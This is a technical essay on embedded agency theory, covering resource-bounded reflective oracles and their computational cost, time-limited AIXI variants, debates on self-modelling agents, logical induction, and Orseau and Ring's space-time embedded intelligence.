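
When it wakes, the agent assigns heads probability 1/2, if each possible awakening after tails takes one extra bit to specify. It takes the decision at the other awakening as given, so it values the bet at ½ · 11 − ½ · 9 = 1 and accepts. On Sunday it foresees that it will accept the later bets whatever it does now. The Sunday bet adds ½ · 16 − ½ · 13 = 1.5, so it accepts that too and loses 2 overall however the coin lands. An evidential agent with the same probabilities would expect its other awakening to choose as it does, so it would value the bet on waking at ½ · 11 − ½ · 18 = −3.5 and decline.

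## Can a reflective oracle be given a time limit?

No program can compute the answers of a full reflective oracle, because they must be correct for machines that run for any length of time. If they must be correct only for machines that run within a stated time limit, a program can compute them, but the computation required rises steeply with the limit.

### Oracles that are right about a chosen set of queries

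Fallenstein and colleagues already defined weaker oracles in their 2015 paper on game theory. They call an oracle reflective on R, where R is a set of queries, if it meets the reflective conditions on every query in R. Its answers to other queries can be anything. They prove that one can make any oracle reflective on any set R by changing only its answers to the queries in R.

For some finite sets of queries, an elementary proof is enough. The set must be closed, meaning that its machines only make queries in the set, whatever answers they receive. It must also be bounded, meaning that no machine makes more than some number B of queries in one run. An oracle for n such queries is a list of n probabilities, x₁ to xₙ, and each machine's probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in these numbers.

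Suppose machine M₁ asks twice whether M₂ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 if both answers are 1. M₂ asks once whether M₁ outputs 1 with probability above 1/4, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x₁ be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to the query about M₁, and x₂ the same for M₂. Then

P(M₁ outputs 1) = x₂² and P(M₂ outputs 1) = 1 − x₁

If x₂ were above 1/2, M₁ would output 1 with probability above 1/4, so x₁ would have to be 1. M₂ would then never output 1, so x₂ would have to be 0, a contradiction. A value of x₂ below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way, so x₂ = 1/2, which requires x₁ = 1/2 too.

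Fallenstein and colleagues translate any finite, closed and bounded set into a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. The game has n(2B + 1) players, which is three for the liar machine. The example has n = 2 and B = 2, so it needs two main players, four copy players and four auxiliary players. An auxiliary player earns p(1 − q) from one action and (1 − p)q from the other, where p is the probability that the copy chooses 1 and q is the probability that its main player does. The copy is rewarded for matching the auxiliary player. If p and q differed, the auxiliary player would prefer one action, and the copy's best response would remove that preference, so p must equal q at equilibrium.

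The oracle exists because every finite game has an equilibrium, as Nash proved. This existence proof does not require infinite tables, and any algorithm that finds equilibria also finds the oracle.

### Why a separate limit for each machine fails

A natural next step is an oracle that is right about all polynomial-time machines, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number n that they receive as input. The forum post *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that this does not impose a real time limit, because a machine can pass on a larger n each time it consults the oracle.

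Let A be a program that prints 0 or 1 after an extremely long time. The machine Em(A) receives a number n and does the following:

1. It runs A for n steps. If A stops, Em(A) outputs what A printed.
2. Otherwise, it asks the oracle whether Em(A) outputs 1 on the input 2^n, and outputs the answer.

Simulating n steps takes time proportional to about n log n, and 2^n is easy to write in binary, as a 1 followed by n zeros. Em(A) therefore runs in polynomial time for every n, so the oracle must be right about it every time. Starting from n = 10, the step limits are 10, then 1,024, then 2^1024 (about 10^308), and eventually one exceeds A's running time. The oracle answers correctly about that call and about every earlier one, back to n = 10.

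Such an oracle exists, since any full reflective oracle meets the requirement. But such an oracle would give the output of every program that halts, no matter how long it takes, and this would solve the consistent guessing problem. No program can solve that problem, so the time limit on each machine does not make the oracle computable.

### One limit for the whole chain of calls

The post addresses this by setting n once, at the start. Every machine in the chain of calls must then keep both its running time and its query length within the same bound f(n), where f is any increasing function. If f(n) = n² and n = 10, each machine has 100 steps. Em(A) can still query the oracle about itself on the input 1,024, but if that call exceeds the bound, the oracle may return anything.

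Another forum post, *bounded oracle induction*, states the resulting definition more clearly. The oracle must meet the usual reflective conditions for any machine that stays within the limit and only asks about machines that also stay within it. If a machine breaks the limit, the oracle may randomise in any way.

*Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* argues that these oracles exist because there are only finitely many queries of length up to f(n). A commenter thought this argument was not rigorous but expected it to work. The 2015 theorem about finite sets can make it rigorous if every machine has a clock that stops it with the output 0 when it exceeds f(n) steps or starts to write a query that is too long. The set of all permitted queries is then finite, closed and bounded, so the theorem provides an oracle for the machines with clocks. This oracle is also correct about every original machine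 that keeps to the limit, because the clock never stops such a machine.

The set is finite but very large. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits, so even a limit of 20 could require a game with 86 million players.

### What a machine can do with a bounded oracle

*Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* uses F^FRO to denote the class of problems that a machine can solve in time f(n) with an oracle whose limit is f(n). The class cF^cFRO is defined the same way, except that both limits are larger by a constant factor c. The post states two theorems.

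The first is FSPACE ⊆ cF^cFRO. Any problem that an ordinary program can solve using f(n) units of memory can be solved in time c·f(n) with the bounded oracle, even though the ordinary program might run for exponentially longer. For example, a program that counts through every value of a 100-bit number takes about 2^100 steps.

The proof divides the computation among a long chain of machines. The first machine runs the program for a few steps, then copies the program's memory into an oracle query about what a second machine would output if it continued from there. The second machine does the same with a third, and so on. Each machine needs only enough time to run its few steps and copy the memory, and the answer returns along the chain.

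A commenter found this proof unclear, but an argument working backwards from the last machine supports it. That machine detects that the program has stopped and outputs its result with certainty, so the oracle must report that result correctly. The machine before it therefore also outputs the result with certainty, and so on back to the first. Errors do not build up, because every probability along the chain is 0 or 1. The argument requires the program to stop, because if it returned to an earlier state, the chain would form a loop and either answer would be consistent.

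The second theorem is NF ⊆ cF^cFRO, for any f that a machine can compute in time proportional to f. NF contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine solves in time f(n). Such a machine may guess, and it accepts if at least one sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. An example is deciding whether any of the roughly one billion ways to assign true or false to 30 variables satisfies a formula.

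A machine with the oracle needs one query. Suppose A′ picks an assignment at random and outputs 1 if it satisfies the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, A′ outputs 1 with probability at least 2^−30, and otherwise with probability 0. Asking the oracle whether the probability is above 2^−31 separates these cases with certainty. The threshold must lie strictly between 0 and 2^−30, since at exactly 2^−30 the oracle could return either answer for a formula with one solution.

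The post describes its results as "super-preliminary", after about two hours' work, and a commenter asked for an upper bound on the power of the class. The chain argument proves more than the two theorems. Take an ordinary program that runs for 2^n steps with no limit on memory. For each step t and each memory cell i, let a machine compute the contents of cell i after step t. These depend only on cell i and its two neighbours one step earlier, so the machine queries the oracle about those three cells and applies the program's rule. The numbers t and i have about n digits each, so every machine runs in time roughly proportional to n. By induction from the first step, all the answers are certain and correct.

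A bounded oracle therefore gives its users the results of computations exponentially longer than its limit. Both theorems are special cases of this, because time exponential in f(n) is enough to carry out any computation with f(n) units of memory, or to try every sequence of f(n) guesses. Fixing n stops the allowance from growing indefinitely, but the permitted queries are still long enough to count to an exponentially large number.

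The finite fixed point also gives a rough upper bound on the power of a machine with the bounded oracle. The conditions on the oracle's answers form a system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose size is exponential in f(n). Known algebraic methods can solve such systems using memory polynomial in their size, so an ordinary program with memory exponential in f(n) can do whatever the machine can.

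### The cost of finding the answers

Even a short list of queries can be hard to answer, because the answers can determine a Nash equilibrium of any game with rational payoffs. If two players have 100 actions each, each player has 4,950 pairs of actions to compare, so 9,900 answers are enough to determine an equilibrium. An efficient method for finding the answers would therefore also find equilibria efficiently.

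Nobody knows an efficient method for computing a Nash equilibrium. According to the encyclopedia article *PPAD (complexity)*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that this problem is complete for a class called PPAD in games with at least three players, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it.

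A typical PPAD problem involves a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. The given path must end somewhere, so a solution exists, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. Equilibrium problems also have a guaranteed solution, and the difficulty is finding it.

The oracle's exact probabilities may be irrational. The version of the liar machine that makes its query twice forces the oracle to return 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, which a program that prints the answer as a fraction can only approximate. For games with three or more players, the PPAD result likewise concerns approximate equilibria.

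PPAD-completeness suggests that the task is hard but does not prove it, because an efficient algorithm for the whole class might exist. For a resource-bounded oracle, the argument about memory cells does prove it. Some problems solvable in 2^n steps provably cannot be solved in polynomial time. If a polynomial-time program could compute the answers of an oracle with a polynomial limit, it could solve all of those problems, so no such program exists. In the worst case, the time needed to answer a query grows exponentially with the limit.

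An agent would not always need the whole oracle. In a known game, the only relevant queries are those that the players' programs can make. But an agent that learns with a mixture of all programs within the limit cannot restrict the queries this way, because the mixture includes programs that query the oracle about long computations.

### Which steps of reflective AIXI fit within a limit?

Suppose the bounded oracle is available and each call to it takes one step. Some parts of reflective AIXI would still run too long.

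Rejection sampling is the clearest case, because it stops with probability 1 but has no fixed time by which it must stop. For a past of 100 fair coin flips, it takes at least 2^100 rounds on average, since the mixture's probabilities for the 2^100 possible pasts add up to one.

Binary search can instead find the next prediction. Suppose a machine draws one hypothesis, runs it for 100 bits and outputs 1 if the result equals the past. If this happens with probability 2^−100, about 110 queries, each comparing the probability with a threshold, determine it to within a thousandth of its size. The same search gives the probability of the past followed by a 1, and dividing this by the first probability gives the predicted probability that the next bit is 1. Each further binary digit of precision takes one more query and makes the threshold one digit longer, so the limit on query length also limits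 the precision.

Planning also takes less computation. With two actions and ten steps, a comparison machine can play out one random future for each current action instead of searching every future. It draws the percepts from the mixture and queries the oracle for the best action at each later step, which takes 18 queries in all. It then outputs the first action with probability ½ · (R₁ − R₂ + 1), where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two futures, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over the random draws, this is the probability that the full search would give, because the later actions are optimal. The agents in the 2015 paper already compare their actions this way for a single decision. If the horizon is infinite, the machine has to cut each future off at some step.

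A time limit also creates a problem with self-reference. The machine Q, which predicts using queries about its own completion, may run forever while it adds up contributions from infinitely many hypotheses. Under a time limit, the predictor can use finitely many hypotheses and give each a clock, so that every hypothesis produces an output. But simulation adds overhead, so a predictor that can run any hypothesis with time limit f needs more time than f, and is therefore no longer one of its own hypotheses.

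Giving the oracle a second, larger time limit solves much of this problem. If the predictor runs within the oracle's limit, a hypothesis with the smaller limit can query the oracle about the predictor instead of running it. The environment that always outputs the less likely bit needs only one such query, so it remains in the hypothesis class.

### A bounded predictor

*Bounded oracle induction* applies this idea to logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. These probabilities are market prices, chosen so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The post's version predicts the first l(t) bits of a sequence on day t, and its traders are programs that run for at most f(t) steps.

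The predictor is itself a machine that outputs a random string of bits:

1. With probability 2^−(t+3), it outputs a string of fair coin flips.
2. Otherwise, it draws a random trader and a random budget. The trader returns a constraint, such as "bit 3 or bit 7 is 1".
3. It outputs a string drawn approximately from its own distribution, given that the constraint holds.

The third step is circular, and the oracle handles it the same way it handles the liar machine. A trader places no constraint on the predictor if it runs too long, makes a forbidden query, returns an impossible constraint or might exceed its budget. The predictor then simply copies its own distribution.

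The binary search stops after l(t) + log₂ l(t) + 2t + 7 queries, with the logarithm rounded up. For t = 10 and l(t) = 16, that is 47 queries. The coin flips in the first step give each 16-bit string a probability of at least 2^−29, so an interval of width 2^−47 estimates that probability to within about four parts in a million. Without the coin flips, a string's probability could be too small for the search to distinguish from zero.

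The oracle needs a time limit of order l³ + t³l² + l·f + f·log f. With f(t) = 1,000 in the same example, these terms add up to about 286,000, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. The oracle must therefore cover machines that run far longer than the traders do.

The post claims that no trader within its time limit can exploit the predictor, but leaves the proofs to a later post. Whether the predictor has all the useful properties of logical induction depends on a conjecture about which traders its betting rules can imitate.

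### Has anyone built a time-bounded reflective AIXI?

Hutter's AIXItl is a version of AIXI that considers only programs of length up to l that run for at most t steps per decision. *Resource Limited Reflective Oracles* states that a reflective version can probably be built, but does not build one. *Bounded Oracle Induction* mentions an AIXI variant only as a possible later development.

A commenter on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* reported writing reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI in Haskell. The code "typechecks", which means its data types are consistent but doesn't show that it can find an oracle's answers. The commenter didn't mention a time limit.

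Later work has kept the unlimited oracle. Wyeth and Hutter wrote in 2025 that reflective AIXI's main serious limitation is that it is still computationally unbounded, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Kusum's 2026 results also assume an oracle without a time limit. No time-bounded reflective AIXI appears to have been published. A finite horizon, time-limited hypotheses and an oracle with a larger time limit would be enough to define one, but its designer would still have to prove what it learns and how well it acts.

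## Does it help to make the environment computationally smaller than the agent?

With a reflective oracle, an agent's hypotheses can include environments as powerful as the agent itself, but computing the oracle's answers can take exponentially long even under a time limit. A simpler way to get a computable agent is to exclude such environments. The designer admits only environments that run within t steps and gives the agent enough time to evaluate all of them. If the true environment runs within t steps, the agent's hypotheses include it, and the agent needs no oracle.

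### Hutter's time-limited mixture

Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent of this kind. Its hypotheses are environments whose programs have at most l bits and need at most t steps to compute a probability. Without the actions, its mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−|ρ| · ρ(x), summed over every program ρ that keeps to both limits

where |ρ| is the length of the program in bits. As l and t grow, ξ approaches AIXI's own mixture. For fixed limits the sum is finite and a clock can stop any program that overruns, so an ordinary computer can calculate ξ exactly. If l = 20, every hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^−20, so the agent's excess log loss is at most 20 bits as long as the true environment is in the class.

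Hutter compares this agent with one that already knows its environment and plans by checking every possible future. The learning agent takes about 2^l times as long. With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten steps, there are about a million futures. If t = 1,000, the informed agent needs about a billion steps per action, which takes about one second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. With l = 20, the learning agent needs about 13 days per action on the same computer.

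Many problems have environments that take little computation, and Hutter's examples include classifying objects and minimising a function that is quick to evaluate. He also names environments that take a lot of computation, such as the chemistry of biomolecules and games against a sophisticated opponent, though he adds that the opponent's abilities may be limited too. He offers the restriction for the first kind of problem, and nobody appears to have proposed it as an account of embedded agents.

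*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) had already reported that a time-limited mixture is suitable for predicting sequences but fails for an agent that acts. One weakness of such an agent, according to the 2007 paper, is that its guarantee only compares it with agents that plan by brute force. In chess, it would beat any program that searches every line of play within a reasonable time, but such programs play very badly.

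Hutter's remedy is AIXItl, which searches through policies instead of environments. To choose each action, it runs every policy of up to l bits for t steps. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To exclude inflated estimates, it keeps only policies for which it has found a proof that the estimate never exceeds the expected reward under AIXI's full mixture. It finds these proofs at the start by checking every string of length L, which takes on the order of L² · 2^L steps. For strings of only 100 bits, that is about 10^34 steps. Each later decision takes on the order of 2^l · t steps.

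AIXItl does not limit the environments it uses to measure reward, but it runs about 2^l times longer than any policy it considers. Hutter doubts that this gap can be closed by an agent that runs in time t and is at least as good as every other agent that runs in time t.

### A world that is cheap to run but hard to predict

The limit t in Hutter's mixture applies to calculating probabilities, which can be much harder than running the environment. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which the player sees a 512-bit string h and presses one of two buttons. The player then sees a 256-bit string s from which a standard scrambling function, SHA512, produces h. One button pays a dollar and the other pays nothing.

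A computer can run this game quickly by picking s at random and scrambling it to get h. But a hypothesis has to assign h a probability before s appears, which requires working out whether any s produces h. No known method does this in a reasonable time, so the true environment is outside the class for any practical t.

The class can still contain a substitute that treats h and s as random bits. In each round, the substitute gives the two strings a probability of 2^−768, while the true probability is about 2^−256, so its log loss is about 512 bits higher than the true environment's. But it predicts the dollar perfectly. The post presents the game as one that AIXItl cannot learn, but an agent with Hutter's mixture could learn from the substitute which button to press.

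### Why no admitted environment can run a copy

The cost of the restriction follows from three premises:

1. The agent tries every program of up to l bits for t steps, which takes about 2^l · t steps.
2. An exact copy of the agent takes as many steps as the agent does.
3. An admitted environment has at most t steps.

Since 2^l · t is greater than t, no admitted environment can run a copy of the agent. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, the agent needs about a billion steps even before it plans, while each hypothesis is limited to a thousand. Raising t doesn't help, because the agent's own running time rises in proportion. Lowering l narrows the gap, but even at l = 1 the two running times differ by a factor of two, and the agent then has only two programs to choose from.

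AIXItl's program is very short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits. An environment could therefore easily store a copy of the program, but it would not have enough time to run it.

The argument leaves open whether an environment could match a copy's behaviour without running it, and in simple cases it can. Suppose two copies of a time-limited agent meet repeatedly in the two-lane corridor, where they collide if they pick the same lane. If they never randomise and always have the same history, they pick the same lane every time and collide. The hypothesis that the other agent always picks the lane this agent picks takes only a few steps to compute, and it predicts every percept correctly. It is wrong only about what would happen if one agent alone changed lanes.

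No such shortcut works in general, because the diagonal argument also applies to programs with time limits. If an admitted program could always compute which bit the mixture assigns higher probability, with a few bits of program length and a few time steps to spare, then a slightly longer admitted program could output the opposite bit every time. The mixture would never learn to predict that program, even though it is one of the mixture's own hypotheses.

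### A real agent is smaller than its world

To evaluate every admitted environment, an agent must be larger than all of them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment, which contains the agent and everything else, so the agent cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some out, but this agent cannot store even one complete description of its world.

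Suppose a world performs a trillion steps of computation between two of the agent's decisions. These include the agent's own computation, so the agent has at most a trillion steps. If it spreads them evenly over the million programs of up to 20 bits, each hypothesis gets fewer than a million steps. No hypothesis then has enough steps to reproduce even the agent's own computation step by step.

Making the environment computationally smaller than the agent makes AIXI computable, but it doesn't address the objection in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*. *Embedded World-Models* accepts that a theory can be useful even if nobody could ever run it. It objects that AIXI defines rational behaviour only for an agent much larger than the environment it has to learn about, while an agent inside its world faces different kinds of problems, such as reasoning about itself. The restriction still requires the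 agent to be larger than its environment.

The restriction is easier to defend when the agent only needs to predict a small part of its world. A thermostat can regulate temperature without a model of itself or of the people in the building. The restriction is hardest to defend when the environment contains other agents of similar ability, which is the case reflective oracles were meant to cover.

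### The exchange between Taylor and her critics

In 2016, the forum post *World-models containing self-models* argued that self-modelling is a problem for uncomputable agents such as AIXI, which reflective oracles mostly solve, but is not a hard problem for computable agents. In its main example, an agent plays a game in episodes. One action, a trap, gives a fairly large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and plans by searching through sequences of actions. The search assumes that the agent can always choose freely, so it ignores the actions the agent would lose. If the trap gives a reward of 5 and normal play would have given 1 in each of ten steps, the agent keeps choosing the trap because it expects to get 5 and then go on playing.

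The post suggests that the agent also learn a second model, which predicts the next state from the current state alone. This model includes the agent's own behaviour, so it predicts that the agent does nothing after the trap. The agent can then use the first model for its next action and the second for all later steps.

Jessica Taylor, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, made three objections:

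- If the problem is unsolved for AIXI, she saw no reason why it should be solved for bounded agents. A simple time-limited version of Solomonoff induction is not among its own hypotheses either.
- The second model predicts what happens without reasoning about the agent's program. If some property of the program affects the outcome, the agent cannot find this out before the relevant part of the program has run.
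- Reflective oracles have no obvious bounded analogue. An agent with such an oracle can read off the action probabilities of an agent much smarter than itself, and a theory of bounded agents would have to explain how a weak agent can reason about a strong one.

The post's author replied that a bounded system should eventually be able to adopt any computable hypothesis, including one that models the system itself, given enough evidence and some way of reasoning about computations too large to run. He also pointed out that a self-model only has to predict an agent no smarter than the predictor.

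Taylor answered with the calculation from the premises above. If the agent considers all hypotheses of up to l bits that run for up to t steps, a hypothesis about the agent must model a computation of 2^l · t steps in only t steps. Even an exact copy of the agent, which is no smarter than the agent, is a far larger computation than any single hypothesis. She thought that understanding how a hypothesis could model such a large computation would solve a large part of several open problems about embedded agents. The post's author accepted this, and both came to see self-modelling as a case of the general problem of reasoning about large computations.

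One can define a reflective oracle with a time limit, but this doesn't answer Taylor's objection. Such an oracle still gives its users the results of computations exponentially longer than the limit, so it doesn't explain how a weak agent could work out those results.

### Letting the environment call the agent for free

A designer could relax the restriction by not counting the copy's running time. An environment could then call the agent's program and get an action back in a single step. The corridor with a copy in it would take only a few steps to compute, so it would be in the class.

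To use this hypothesis, however, the agent has to know what the call returns. If it ran the copy to find out, it would start the same endless regress that two AIXI-style agents face without an oracle. The answers therefore have to come from somewhere else and be consistent with what the agent actually does.

For a deterministic agent, consistent answers may not exist. If the environment rewards whichever of two actions the call did not return, the call has to return each action with probability 1/2, as with the liar machine. A free call therefore becomes a resource-bounded reflective oracle, which brings back the exponential computation needed to find its answers.

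If an environment depends only on the agent's earlier actions, it can read them from the history without computing them again. But if it contains a copy of the agent that has a different history or moves at the same time as the agent, it has to compute what the copy will do.

The environment is also small only if we don't count the computation behind its calls. In a computable world that contained the copy, something would have to perform the copy's billion steps, so that world would need at least as much computation as the agent does.

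### Admitting only weaker copies

The restriction does allow copies of the agent with tighter limits. An environment can run an agent with limits l′ and t′ if 2^l′ · t′ is at most t. With t = 1,000, it could run an agent that tries all 32 five-bit programs for 20 steps each. That takes 640 steps and leaves 360 for the rest of the environment.

An agent has to be much larger to model agents with more reasonable limits. In the table, each agent tries programs of up to 20 bits and gives each program roughly enough time to run the agent in the row above.

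| Agent | Steps for each hypothesis | Steps for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1,000 | about 10^9 |
| Level 2 | about 10^9 | about 10^15 |
| Level 3 | about 10^15 | about 10^21 |

Each agent can learn to predict the agents at lower levels. Yudkowsky made a similar claim about AIXItl in a mailing-list discussion of a contest in which players judge mathematical statements. He expected AIXItl to learn the contest designer's procedure perfectly if the designer, or a program that imitates the designer, stays within the limits t and l.

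But no agent in the table can run another agent at its own level, just as no halting oracle can answer questions about machines that use it. Two agents at the same level can't both be right to assume the other is weaker. Suppose level 1 agents go left in the corridor. A level 2 agent that expects to meet one goes right, so two level 2 agents with this expectation collide. They can learn from the collision that they were wrong, but their class doesn't include the environment that would explain it by running a level 2 agent.

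The hierarchy works when one system is clearly stronger than the other, as when a large system supervises a small one. It doesn't give the smaller system any way to predict the larger one, and if the two are equally strong, neither can use it to predict the other.

### Predicting large computations approximately

One can often say something useful about a computation without running it. A beginner who watches a grandmaster play another beginner cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. An agent might predict its copy in this way, using hypotheses that take little compute and are right most of the time.

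Bayesian updating gives the agent some protection when the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. MIRI explains that the agent's excess log loss is bounded relative to every hypothesis in the class, whether or not any of them is right.

Suppose the copy's behaviour is deterministic, and the best admitted hypothesis predicts each of its actions with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. This hypothesis loses about 0.47 bits per action, or 469 bits over 1,000 actions. If its weight is 2^−20, the agent loses at most 489 bits over those actions. Under the restriction, the agent's loss can keep growing for as long as the two agents interact. With a reflective oracle and the true environment in the class at the same weight, the agent's total loss would be at most 20 bits, however long they interacted.

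Other guarantees can fail altogether. MIRI mentions that the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, it may misjudge averages and causes, and its beliefs may oscillate forever. Suppose, for example, a coin is fair but the agent's only two hypotheses are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The agent will become almost certain of one hypothesis and then of the other, again and again.

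Kosoy's optimal predictors are an attempt to define the best prediction an efficient program can make. Roughly, a predictor is optimal if it runs efficiently and no other efficient program has a noticeably lower average squared error. In the game with the scrambled strings, no known efficient program can guess the first bit of s from h better than a coin toss, so the best efficient prediction seems to be 1/2, although h practically determines the bit.

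In the 2016 exchange, another commenter suggested that optimal predictors could play the role of reflective oracles for bounded agents, "or at least that's the idea". The same commenter called both tools for analysis rather than algorithms, and expected a real algorithm to look more like the post's proposal, in which the agent gives itself no special treatment. An optimal predictor would answer part of Taylor's objection, since it defines how well a weak agent can predict a strong one, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will be good. If no efficient program can distinguish the strong agent's choices from coin flips, the weak agent can only assign them a probability of 1/2.

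A small agent could also know exactly which world it is in and still be uncertain about what its own beliefs imply, which is called logical uncertainty. In MIRI's example, an agent knows the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but can infer their consequences only very roughly. Standard Bayesian updating does not allow for this, because the agent must have the probability of an observation under each hypothesis before it can tell how much the observation supports that hypothesis. An agent that considers hypotheses too large to run therefore needs a new rule for weighing them.

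Logical induction provides one such rule. Its probabilities are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. A perfect Bayesian never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but avoiding every such set requires knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. Logical induction protects only against bets that a trader can find with limited computation, a weaker standard that a computable reasoner can meet. Traders may still win a limited amount, so the prices can be poor for a long time before they improve, and the method gives no guarantee about any particular meeting with a copy.

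In *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, Wyeth grants that Solomonoff induction is probably an unrealistic model of bounded reasoning because it leaves out logical uncertainty. He still values AIXI as a "limit point" for bounded agents, and doubts that the particular way a system copes with its computational limits will be essential to understanding it. He is fairly enthusiastic about logical induction but not convinced that it will last. His view is plausible for an agent that predicts weather or chemistry, where more computation brings it closer to the ideal, but harder to accept for agents that predict each other. Under the smaller-environment restriction, the copy grows along with the agent, and each hypothesis about the copy stays 2^l times too small.

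### Letting the environment compute the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) makes the opposite assumption, that the environment computes the agent, so the agent can never have more time or memory than the environment provides. The agent is a string of bits somewhere in the environment, for example on one tape of the machine that runs the world. The theory has no time limit t, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The designer sets only a maximum length l for the agent's initial program.

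The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) · [γ_t · u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)], summed over every possible π_t

Here t is the time step, and π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t. The distribution ρ represents what the designer knows about how the world develops, u measures how good the result is, and γ_t is the weight of step t. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, because whatever the agent does or sees is a change in the bits.

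One of their examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern at its centre, its "heart", and it scores 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may drift in and destroy the heart. If a glider arrives after ten steps, a program that needs a hundred steps to compute the perfect response scores at most 10, while a cruder program that dodges after five steps survives. The measure therefore counts thinking time against the agent, which neither AIXI nor the time-limited mixture does.

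An environment that computes the agent can react to the agent's code as well as its behaviour. Orseau and Ring mention an environment that gives a reward of 0 to one program and 1 to all others, so no agent can match every other agent in all environments. A reflective oracle would not help here, because a rewritten program with the same behaviour would receive a reward of 1.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Wyeth discusses an argument by Nate Soares about a "mind reader" who has the agent's code and will only strike a bargain if the agent commits by running a certain program internally. Soares argues that AIXI approximations cannot learn to do this because they have no concept of an environment that reads their code. Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur. He suggests that if they did, a designer could let the agent choose some of its own computations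 the way it chooses its actions.

Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids the self-reference problem. It evaluates every program by what happens when the environment runs it, and selects the best one. That program may or may not contain a model of itself, depending on whether one helps it in its environment. An environment can contain two copies of the agent without difficulty, since it computes both.

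But the theory doesn't describe how the selected program should form beliefs about its copy. Someone outside the world has to select the program, using a distribution ρ over everything the world might do and enough computing power to evaluate every candidate. MIRI objects that the theory defines intelligence through a kind of super-intelligent designer, whereas an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to decide how to think. Wyeth regards selecting a program for a known environment as tool design, and he doesn't expect a clean decision theory for it. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring concede that their equation would be difficult to solve and that "we greatly lack insight into" ρ.
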